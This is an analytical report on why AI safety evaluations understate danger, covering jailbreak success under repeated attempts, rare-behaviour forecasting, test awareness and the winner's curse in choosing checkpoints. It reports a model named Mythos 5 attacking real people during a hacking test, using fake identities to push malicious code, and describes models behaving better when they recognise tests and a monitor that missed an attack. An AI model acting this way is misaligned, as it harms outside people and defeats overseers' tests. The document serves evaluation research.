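The table applies this formula to an invented case in which the tests cover levels 0 to 5 with a sensitivity of 1 per level, and regulators want to know when a system passes level 4.

| True level | Average estimate | Average gap | Chance of detecting that the system has passed level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | Not yet passed |
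| 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 39% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 63% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 63% |

While capability stays within the range of the tests, the gap is roughly constant, and an evaluator who knew the sensitivity could add it back. Beyond level 5, the results stop changing and the gap grows as fast as capability. Doubling the sensitivity of the existing tests would halve the gap at level 5 but only reduce it from 4.0 to 3.5 at level 8. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They add that competition between developers can prevent this investment or stop anyone from acting on the results.

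Evaluators' hacking tests are already too easy to measure the limits of some models. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range UK AISI had built (a cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks). The result proves that both models are at least that capable, but not how much more capable they could be.

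The theory places danger on a single scale, which does not fit biological danger well because AI helped novices greatly with problems on a computer but hardly at all in the Active Site laboratory. Bova and colleagues also accept that sensitivity is hard to measure, and without a measurement the evaluator knows the direction of the error but not its size.

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to quantify. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict how often a persistent user will succeed from a smaller number of attempts at the same requests. Their method, SABER, gives each harmful request its own chance of success per attempt and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, the same curve that can represent a forecast. When the number of attempts rises from n to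 a larger N, the share of requests that the model has never answered harmfully shrinks in a predictable way:

**share still refused after N = share still refused after n × (n / N)^α**

Here α is the first parameter of the beta distribution. A low α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so further attempts add little. With the values that Feng and colleagues use in one of their simulations (α = 0.4, β = 4), a red team that tried each request once would report a 9% success rate, although 74% of requests would succeed within 100 attempts and 89% within 1,000.

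Simple extrapolation can also overshoot. If every request had the same 9% chance of success per attempt, nearly all would succeed within 100 attempts, instead of about three quarters. SABER accounts for differences between requests. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The fitted curve applies only to the requests and procedure that produced it. The ranking of procedures can also change with the number of attempts. In one comparison, the procedure that did worse on first attempts was ahead by the fifteenth.

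Early tests can also understate danger when a model lacks tools or running time, and its reasons for stopping can suggest how much those limits mattered. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges at UK AISI to see whether they would attack people who had nothing to do with the task. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code to such a person. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. The result is much less reassuring for GPT-5.5, because better tools might remove the obstacles. A third model, Opus 4.8, tried in 8% of runs but often reached the limit on how much text it could process, and the researchers think the rate could have been higher in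 longer runs.

### From a small test set to deployment

Even with perfect elicitation, a small sample understates the worst case. A rate measured on randomly chosen prompts is right on average, but the most dangerous prompt among a thousand is usually milder than the most dangerous among a million. Small risks also add up over many requests. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

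Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the worst case at deployment from the worst cases in a test set. Instead of recording whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, they measure the probability that it would, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 looks harmless in a yes-or-no test, but this measure distinguishes it from one that the model always refuses. The forecast then takes four steps:

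1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters at deployment, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back to a probability.

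The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It implies that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's chance of a harmful answer by a constant factor. Suppose that chance is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst prompt in 100 and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the chance is about one in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A red team that took one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

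Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten chemical and nine biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the misses must have been large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for an alternative that fitted a curve to all the prompts, and underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast.

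The method seems to avoid Kaur's limit, under which each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts. It does this by assuming that the pattern among the ten worst test prompts continues beyond them. If the real danger lies in a kind of prompt that the test set lacks, the extrapolation won't reveal it. The method also assumes that deployment prompts resemble test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one chosen harmful answer or keyword, which is only a stand-in for useful help.

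*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a test designed to resemble real use. But a problem slightly rarer than the test's detection limit of about one in 35,000 could still occur nearly 290 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations.

### Test awareness and the case of Mythos 5

A model shows test awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. If it behaves better during the test, the test understates the model's danger. Using more prompts, or more representative ones, does not correct this as long as the model can still recognise the test.

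The clearest recent case involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times on seven models in July 2026. To measure the most the models could do, the institute gave them internet access and switched off their developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, the models acted against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of the nine, the model proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

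Nine in 43 is 21%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Before release, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. In September, after a separate incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real software repository, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. If such an exercise had produced the behaviour 21% of the time, 13 independent runs would have had a 95% chance of exposing it, so the audits needed a different kind of trial rather than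 a much larger number of trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues then compared Mythos 5 with other models in their simulated challenges.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
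| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's earlier tests had put Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly level, but here they differ by a factor of more than seven. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 do far better. Anthropic and UK AISI agree on that improvement but explain it differently.

Anthropic suggests that changes in training are responsible. It found that Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing its task, and that this tendency had become less common in newer models. The tendency also declined on a test that had played no part in the training when researchers added more training exercises in good behaviour. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of successive models, because the researchers changed the training themselves. But these exercises might also teach a model to recognise tests.

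UK AISI's researchers say they cannot confidently credit better training, because the newer Claude models are also much more likely to suspect that their alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, but it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when researchers asked afterwards. Anthropic's and UK AISI's positions are fairly close, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement. Anthropic calls its explanation a hypothesis and is cautious about generalising from simulations, while UK AISI does not deny that training may have helped.

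If Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test, its attack rate in the remaining runs is the measured 0.3% divided by the share of runs in which it failed to recognise one.

| Share of runs in which it recognises the test | Implied rate when it does not |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| 99.5% | 60% |

For test awareness to explain the whole improvement from 60%, the model would have to recognise the test in 199 out of 200 runs. That is a demanding requirement, so better training probably explains part of the improvement. But recognition in 90% of runs would be enough to hide a rate ten times the measured one. Nobody knows how often the model recognised the test, because it can do so without mentioning it in its reasoning. In a different simulation, where Anthropic recreated the conditions of the repository incident, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still took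 severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

A model may do well on a test because it is safe or because it recognises the test, and more tests of the same kind cannot show which. An evaluator needs to vary how recognisable the test is and see whether behaviour changes. UK AISI has built a more realistic test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company, and it substantially reduces how often models consider that they may be under test. If harmful behaviour became more common there, test awareness would have been hiding it.

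Developers rarely report how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's readings of the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. If the model behaved perfectly in that 43% and would otherwise have misbehaved as often as in the rest, the true rate of misbehaviour would be 1.75 times the measured one. The correction would be much larger if the model recognised mainly the most dangerous scenarios.

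Asking models about their intentions is a poor substitute for observing what they do. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident and found that six of seven models often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. All six would have passed a test made up of such questions.

### The floor set by a shared blind spot

These errors change how far repeated null results should move the estimate. Suppose five campaigns have each found nothing in the earlier model with a 20% prior estimate. If each campaign would independently detect the danger half the time, a dangerous model would pass all five with a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Assuming no false alarms, this is also the likelihood ratio, and it lowers the estimate to 0.8%.

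Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole procedure is blind to the danger, perhaps because the model recognises every test or because all five teams lack the same tool. A dangerous model then passes for certain if the procedure is blind, and 3% of the time if it is not:

**likelihood ratio = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ = 0.52**

The prior odds of 0.25 become 0.13, and the estimate falls only to about 11%. More campaigns would barely lower it further, because the likelihood ratio cannot fall below the probability of blindness. The table shows the estimate for different values of that probability.

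| Chance that the procedure is blind | After one null campaign | After five | After any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.1% | 0.8% | Approaches 0% |
| 10% | 12.1% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 13.5% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 18.4% | 16.8% | 16.7% |

If a red-teaming procedure has a 50% chance of being blind to a dangerous model, any number of null results from it can lower the risk estimate no further than one null result from a campaign known to detect half of dangerous models. After five null results, if the model is dangerous, there is a 97% chance that the procedure is blind to it. A sixth null result from the same procedure would lower the estimate only from 11.4% to 11.3%. A null result from a new method that detected half of dangerous models, including half of those the first procedure is blind to, would lower it to 6%.

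The relevant probability is the chance that a test is blind to danger given that the model is dangerous. This may be higher than the chance for models in general, because a model capable enough to be dangerous may also be better at recognising tests. Positive controls reveal a blind spot only if the control model hides its danger in the same way as the model being tested.

Separate safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and flag sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed Mythos 5's repository attack because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. Running the same monitor again, or having a different one read the same reasoning, might well have produced the same mistake.

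Developers sometimes argue that their assessments would have found a problem. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic argued in April that its assessment would probably have caught Mythos Preview, an earlier model, if it had been coherently misaligned. Redwood calls the probability of catching such a model the assessment's reliability. If there are no false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a null result is one minus the reliability. Five campaigns with a 50% chance of sharing a blind spot have a combined reliability of only 48%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.52. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common, and hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes. Assigning probabilities to these possibilities would let readers calculate how much a clean assessment should change their estimate of risk.

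### Errors in the other direction

Some errors make a system look more dangerous than it is. If its training data included test questions and their answers, a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Graders also raise false alarms. A single false alarm can set the result when the estimate is the highest level at which any test reports success, as in the model by Bova and colleagues. If ten tests are above a system's true level and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm, the estimate has an 18% chance of being too high. Bova and colleagues assume that false alarms don't occur.

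Unrealistic conditions can also exaggerate how often a model misbehaves. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 comes from a test with the misuse filters off, and some of the test's tasks were faulty. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions for those tasks prohibited using the network that the intended solution required, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in seven of ten such runs. But UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty tasks explain only some of the misbehavior.

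A model that recognises a simulation may also attack because it believes nobody will get hurt. In the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had described the real people it was attacking as simulated. When the researchers replayed the incident with 16 changes to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real, it continued attacking in every sample. It did so in three of 25 samples even when the notes also told it not to attack.

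False alarms and missed dangers do not usually cancel out, because people are more likely to find and correct the false alarms. A developer who receives a bad result has good reason to check the grader and repeat the test, and anyone can rerun a cyberattack to see whether it works. People seldom check a clean result as carefully. UK AISI discovered the July incident only because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

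## Why the safest-looking checkpoint is less safe than it looks

A clean result needs the most checking when a developer has picked it out of several. It is sensible to test every available checkpoint and release the one with the fewest harmful answers, but that checkpoint's score will tend to understate its true rate of harmful answers. This tendency, called the winner's curse, remains even if the test is realistic, no checkpoint hides anything and the developer reports the score honestly.

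### Eight equally harmful checkpoints

Suppose a developer tests eight checkpoints, each on its own 100 prompts, and each checkpoint gives a harmful answer to 5% of prompts. The average count is five harmful answers, but counts vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the counts follow a bell curve, the lowest of the eight rates averages 1.9%. An exact calculation, which accounts for the fact that counts cannot fall below zero, gives 2.2%. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest rate and reports that rate would therefore, on average, report less than half the true rate. Picking that checkpoint also wouldn't improve safety, because all eight are equally harmful.

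A fixed limit does not protect against this. If a model may give at most three harmful answers in 100, a single checkpoint with a 5% rate passes 26% of the time. If all eight checkpoints have that rate, the chance that at least one passes is 91%.

Real checkpoints differ somewhat in their true rates. If those rates average 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the lowest-scoring checkpoint gets about 1.6%, and its true rate is about 4.4% (the exact figures are 2.0% and 4.5%). It is therefore about 0.6 points better than the average checkpoint, but its score suggests an improvement of 3.4 points, and about five sixths of that is luck. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise says that choosing this way is not a bad decision, but the estimate that comes with it is too optimistic.

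The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. A builder who wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the costs. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called the general problem the "optimizer's curse". In their simplest case, three options have the same true value, and the one that looks best appears, on average, 0.85 standard errors better than it is.

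The error shrinks as the options' true values get further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an error of 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one.

### How the error depends on candidates and prompts

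A checkpoint's measured rate is its true rate plus sampling error. If the true rates have standard deviation τ, and the error has variance σ²/n when each checkpoint answers n prompts, then the measured rates have variance τ² + σ²/n. The lowest measured rate is, on average, κ standard deviations below the mean, where κ depends only on the number of checkpoints. κ is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen.

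Only part of that distance is real. The real share is τ² / (τ² + σ²/n), the same weight that an evaluator gives to data when combining them with a forecast. The rest is luck:

**how far the winner's score is too low = κ × (σ²/n) / √(τ² + σ²/n)**

In the example, σ²/n is 4.75 and τ² is 1 (in squared percentage points), so the score is too low by 1.42 × 4.75 / 2.40, or 2.8 points. The table applies the formula to other cases with the same average rate and spread.

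| Checkpoints compared | Error with 100 prompts each | With 400 | With 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.46 |

Adding candidates raises the error slowly, and adding prompts lowers it faster. Using four times as many prompts halves the error if the candidates are practically tied, and cuts it to about a quarter if their real differences are much larger than the noise. The error is largest when evaluators compare many similar candidates on few prompts. This is the situation with late checkpoints from a single training run when few experts are available to test them.

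Giving every checkpoint the same prompts reduces the bias from picking the lowest score. An unusually easy set of prompts lowers all eight scores together, so it does not affect which checkpoint looks safest. If half the error variance is shared by all eight, the lowest score is too low by 1.8 points instead of 2.8. The shared error still affects the published score, but can move it in either direction.

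A developer with only one candidate can have the same problem. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a developer who adopts a change only if it raises the system's score, when the change actually makes the system worse by one standard error. If the score rises by chance and the developer adopts the change, its measured effect is too favourable by about 1.5 standard errors on average. For the same reason, a safety fix will look better than it is if a company keeps it only when the measured harm rate falls.

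### Best-of-many scores in practice

The best-documented cases come from public leaderboards, which rank models by performance. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks on which 173 systems had scores. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated error in the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

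Xu and colleagues' method redraws the tasks at random many times and ranks the systems again each time. It measures how far each new winner's score exceeds that system's score on the full set, then scales the average excess to the full number of tasks. To check the method, they picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for the winner from 2.38 points to 0.73.

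A company can add to the error by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test versions privately and withhold the scores they did not want. Meta tested 27 versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The site also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

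Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they also ran an experiment in which they entered two identical copies of a model under different names. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about plus or minus 20 points. If those are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably differed, so its best score would have reflected both real quality and luck.

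These leaderboards measure coding success and user preference. Little seems to be public about how often developers choose among versions by safety score, or how many versions they compare when they do. Outside evaluators who saw only the final checkpoint could not observe either. To correct a published harm rate, a reader would need to know how many versions the developer compared, how many prompts were used, and whether the rate came from the same test the developer used to choose the version.

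### Repeated selection on the same items

During development, a team usually changes a model, tests it, keeps the change if the score improves and repeats, often with the same test. Hu and Tang studied this process in October 2026 with small language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and a program scored them on a fixed set of items and kept the best if it beat the current version. After 20 rounds, the researchers compared the final score with accuracy on 600 items that were not used to select versions.

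The final score overstated the model's accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Hu and Tang preregistered this comparison and ran it eight times in each of four settings, so it is fairly strong evidence, although the reduction in overstatement fell just short of statistical significance in one setting.

The process could report progress where there was none. When a newer model started from instructions that were already good, its 16-item scores rose by 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. GEPA, an existing program that searches for better prompts, had the same problem. With 16 items, it reported a gain of 38.8 points on a task where the real gain was 19.2, and a gain of 6.2 points on mathematics problems where the real result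 fell slightly.

All these experiments measured accuracy on tasks such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems, and none measured safety. For a harm rate near 5%, the error in percentage points should be smaller, because chance variation between samples is smaller for rates near zero than for rates near 50%, but it could be larger relative to the rate itself. Overstating performance by three points hardly matters for a model that is 80% accurate, but it makes a harm rate of 5% look like 2%.

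### How the remedies compare

The table shows the results of applying four methods to the eight checkpoints whose true rates differ by about one point. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Method | True rate of the chosen checkpoint | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the winning score | 4.4% | 1.6% | 3.2 points |
| Shrink the winning score toward the average | 4.4% | 4.4% | 0.9 |
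| Test the winner on 100 new prompts | 4.4% | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| Choose on 50 prompts and estimate on the other 50 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 3.0 |

Shrinkage looks best only because the example supplies the average and the spread of the true rates. A developer could hardly work out the spread from eight scores, because luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 2.2 points and the real differences raise it only to 2.4. If the developer assumed a spread of three points instead of the correct one point, shrinkage would put the winner's rate at 2.8%, well below the true 4.4%.

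Shrinkage is most useful when some checkpoints have had less testing than others. A checkpoint that gives harmful answers 5% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 20 prompts but only a 0.6% chance on 100. Ranking by raw score therefore favours whichever checkpoint the developer tested least. Suppose one checkpoint gives no harmful answers in 20 prompts and another gives two in 100. With the prior from the example, shrinkage gives estimates of 4.8% for the first and 4.5% for the second, so the second ranks as safer despite its worse raw score.

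Shrinkage fails when selection reuses the same items. It estimates noise from how much the candidates' scores differ. After several rounds on one test, the current version has been selected partly because it happens to suit those items, and the next candidates are small revisions that inherit the advantage. All their scores are too good by a similar amount, so comparing them does not reveal the error. In 151 of Hu and Tang's runs with 16 items, shrinkage removed most of the overstatement on average, but in individual settings the corrected gains still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high. A developer who patches a model against the same 100 jailbreaks for ten rounds has the same problem, because every late version has been fitted to those jailbreaks.

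A held-out test, on items not used to choose or tune the model, avoids this problem. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 new items, with about a tenth of the resources used for the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error was still as large as a typical gain, so a small held-out test cannot confirm a small improvement. The test also works only once, because if the winner does badly and the developer tries the runner-up on the same items, those items have become part of the selection.

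With sample splitting, a developer uses some of the existing prompts to choose a checkpoint and the rest to estimate its failure rate. This provides a held-out test without extra testing, but both steps become less reliable because each uses fewer prompts. If two checkpoints have true failure rates of 3% and 5%, the chance of picking the worse one rises from under a quarter with 100 prompts each to about 30% with 50.

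Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision by swapping the two halves and averaging the results. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use many splits. They freeze a shortlist of candidates after the search, then repeatedly split items the search did not use, weighting the candidates on one part and scoring them on the other. But different splits can favour different candidates. The average then describes how well the selection procedure works, whereas a regulator needs the harm rate of the one checkpoint the developer will release.

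Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, correct the winning score's confidence interval but not the score itself. Their method finds a range of true values for all the candidates at once, concentrating on those close enough to have plausibly won, and then takes the winner's range from that result. It remains valid when candidates share test items. The interval is as wide as one from the Bonferroni correction when all the candidates are close together, and approaches the ordinary interval when one is far ahead.

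For a checkpoint with two harmful answers in 100, the ordinary 95% interval reaches 7.0%. A correction for eight close competitors extends it to about 9.5%. The corrected interval suits a release decision because the developer can compare its upper end with the highest acceptable rate, but it does not provide a better central estimate.

Correcting the winner's score can add more error than it removes when one candidate is clearly ahead. In Smith and Winkler's example, when the true values are three standard errors apart, the winner looks only 0.07 standard errors better than it is, while splitting the data in half makes the standard error 41% larger. Even when candidates are exactly tied, splitting lowers the average squared error only if there are at least six.

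*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated experiments, where no method was best throughout. Cross-fitting removed bias best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score was best when they differed greatly. Using all the data was always best for choosing between options. The developer should therefore choose the checkpoint using all the results and correct the estimate afterwards, preferably with new prompts. A safety evaluator also has reason to accept some extra noise to reduce bias, because uncorrected bias always makes the model look safer.

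### When the test is wrong in the same direction every time

All these remedies assume that the test is right on average. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show what can happen when it isn't. They simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The usual way of evaluating such programs, which uses a statistical model to predict what would have happened under other assignments, still reported gains of around 60%. Using separate data for choosing and evaluating does not reliably prevent this, because the model used to choose assignments and the model used to evaluate them can make the same mistakes.

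An AI grader could cause the same error in a safety test. If the grader overlooks harmful answers written in a certain style, the checkpoint that uses this style most will have an advantage on the selection prompts, and also on the held-out prompts if the same grader marks them.

A checkpoint that recognises tests is a more serious problem than luck. Suppose seven of the eight checkpoints misbehave 5% of the time everywhere, while the eighth never misbehaves in a test but does so 20% of the time in use. With 100 prompts each, the eighth has the lowest score outright 96% of the time and ties for it otherwise. More prompts make an outright lowest score more likely, and a held-out test that the checkpoint also recognises will give the same result. Choosing the lowest score therefore selects the most dangerous checkpoint, whereas if luck were the only problem, the one chosen would still be at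 least as safe on average as the others.

### Selecting with a test and training against it

Alignment researchers have debated what a developer should do with a test that models might learn to pass without becoming safer. In one invented example, a developer has a list of training methods, and a model trained with a randomly chosen method has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning it has the goals its developers intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a random method and tests it once. If it fails, the developer discards it and starts again with another randomly chosen method, until a model passes.

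Out of 100 such models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the developer needs five or six attempts to get a model that passes. Discarding the failures does not weaken the evidence, because the 50% already allows for misaligned models that pass. However, retesting one model until it passes would weaken the evidence. If each test independently had a 10% chance of passing a misaligned model, the model would more likely than not pass at least one of seven tests.

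The developer could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. The example assumes that a small change to a misaligned model's internal settings is enough to make it pass. Training is likely to make this change before the larger one needed to align the model. The test was informative only because misaligned models usually failed it. If every model passes after this training, aligned or not, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability of alignment stays at 10%.

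Supporters of keeping the test out of training accept that developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and that they look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first pass. This puts most real selection somewhere between random retries and training on the test, though supporters think it is usually closer to random retries. They also accept that the method is weak if aligned models are rare or the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

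Critics object that the attempts are not independent. The methods on the list come from one research community, so perhaps many work or none do. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the models are aligned and that none are, which still averages 10%. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first pass comes after five failures, the chance is 34%, and after 20 failures it is 3%, because the failures make it more likely that no method on the list works. A developer who reports only the successful attempt leaves out evidence that the reader needs.

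The critics also argue that training on a test can sometimes do enough good to justify losing the evidence it provides. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of an aligned model, compared with 50% from selection. They think this is most plausible early in training, before a model has settled goals or the ability to fake them. In their view, the outcome depends on what the rest of the training rewards, not only on how similar passing and failing models are. Selection is also expensive, and few companies would discard five costly training runs to obtain one that passes.

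Both sides' arithmetic is correct, but they disagree about what training does to the model. The test the developer trained on cannot settle this, because the model would pass it often whether it had improved or had only learned to pass. A different test that was not used in training could settle it, and Anthropic used one to check the effect of its extra training exercises after the Mythos 5 incidents. Developers who want to train on safety tests should therefore reserve some of a different kind, since a model that has only learned to pass may also pass new prompts in a familiar format.

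### The most alarming of many results

The winner's curse also exaggerates bad news. Xu and colleagues point out that among systems of equal ability, the scores at the top of a ranking tend to be too high and those at the bottom too low. If a red team tries 20 dangerous tasks 30 times each, and the model's true success rate on every task is 10%, the highest measured rate will average about 21%. A report that leads with this task would make the model's success rate look about twice as high as it is.

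Here too, the evaluator should repeat the test with new attempts before treating the measured rate as the true one. The rate is exaggerated, but a real success still establishes the capability, however many other tasks the team tried.

Large differences remain after the correction. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 had a 60% attack rate and the next-worst of the eight models had 32%. Luck in picking the worst of eight could explain only a small part of that gap.

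## Early results that were later reversed

Selection is only one reason an early result may not last. Since 2024, developers and outside evaluators have published several early conclusions that they or others later revised. Some of the first estimates were wrong about the model tested, and errors like these call for a better test or a better calculation. Others were right but became outdated when the developer changed the model or a stronger one came out, in which case a new test is needed.

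| Case | What changed | Later evidence suggested | Time until the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of DeepSeek-V3 | The elicitation | More capability | Within a single evaluation |
| Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 | The model | Less danger | Between an early snapshot and release |
| Two biology studies from January 2024 | The model | More danger | About 15 months |
| Anthropic's safeguard contests | The number of testers, and the system | More danger, at first sight | Six days after the public round opened |
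| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | The weight given to a warning | More harmful behaviour | About three days |

Some corrections do not require a new experiment. Published conclusions changed when METR removed a penalty from its curve fitting, and again when notebooks from the Active Site trial were reread. With Mythos 5, as with DeepSeek-V3, a different kind of exercise brought out behaviour that earlier audits had missed.

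### A better set-up for the same model

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. It controls how the model plans and which commands it can run. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) shows how much a test can depend on the scaffold. METR gave DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, 83 tasks that take a person between five minutes and eight hours, and ran nearly all of them at least five times. METR's basic scaffold had worked well for most leading models, but it was not enough for DeepSeek-V3, which tended to repeat the same failed action many times.

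METR then switched to a more complicated scaffold called Triframe. At each step, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands based on the plan and three that are not, and scores all six twice. The scaffold runs the command with the highest average score. This significantly improved the results, and METR's final estimate of the model's time horizon was about 30 minutes, level with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had tuned the scaffold on separate development tasks, so the winner's curse does not explain the gain.

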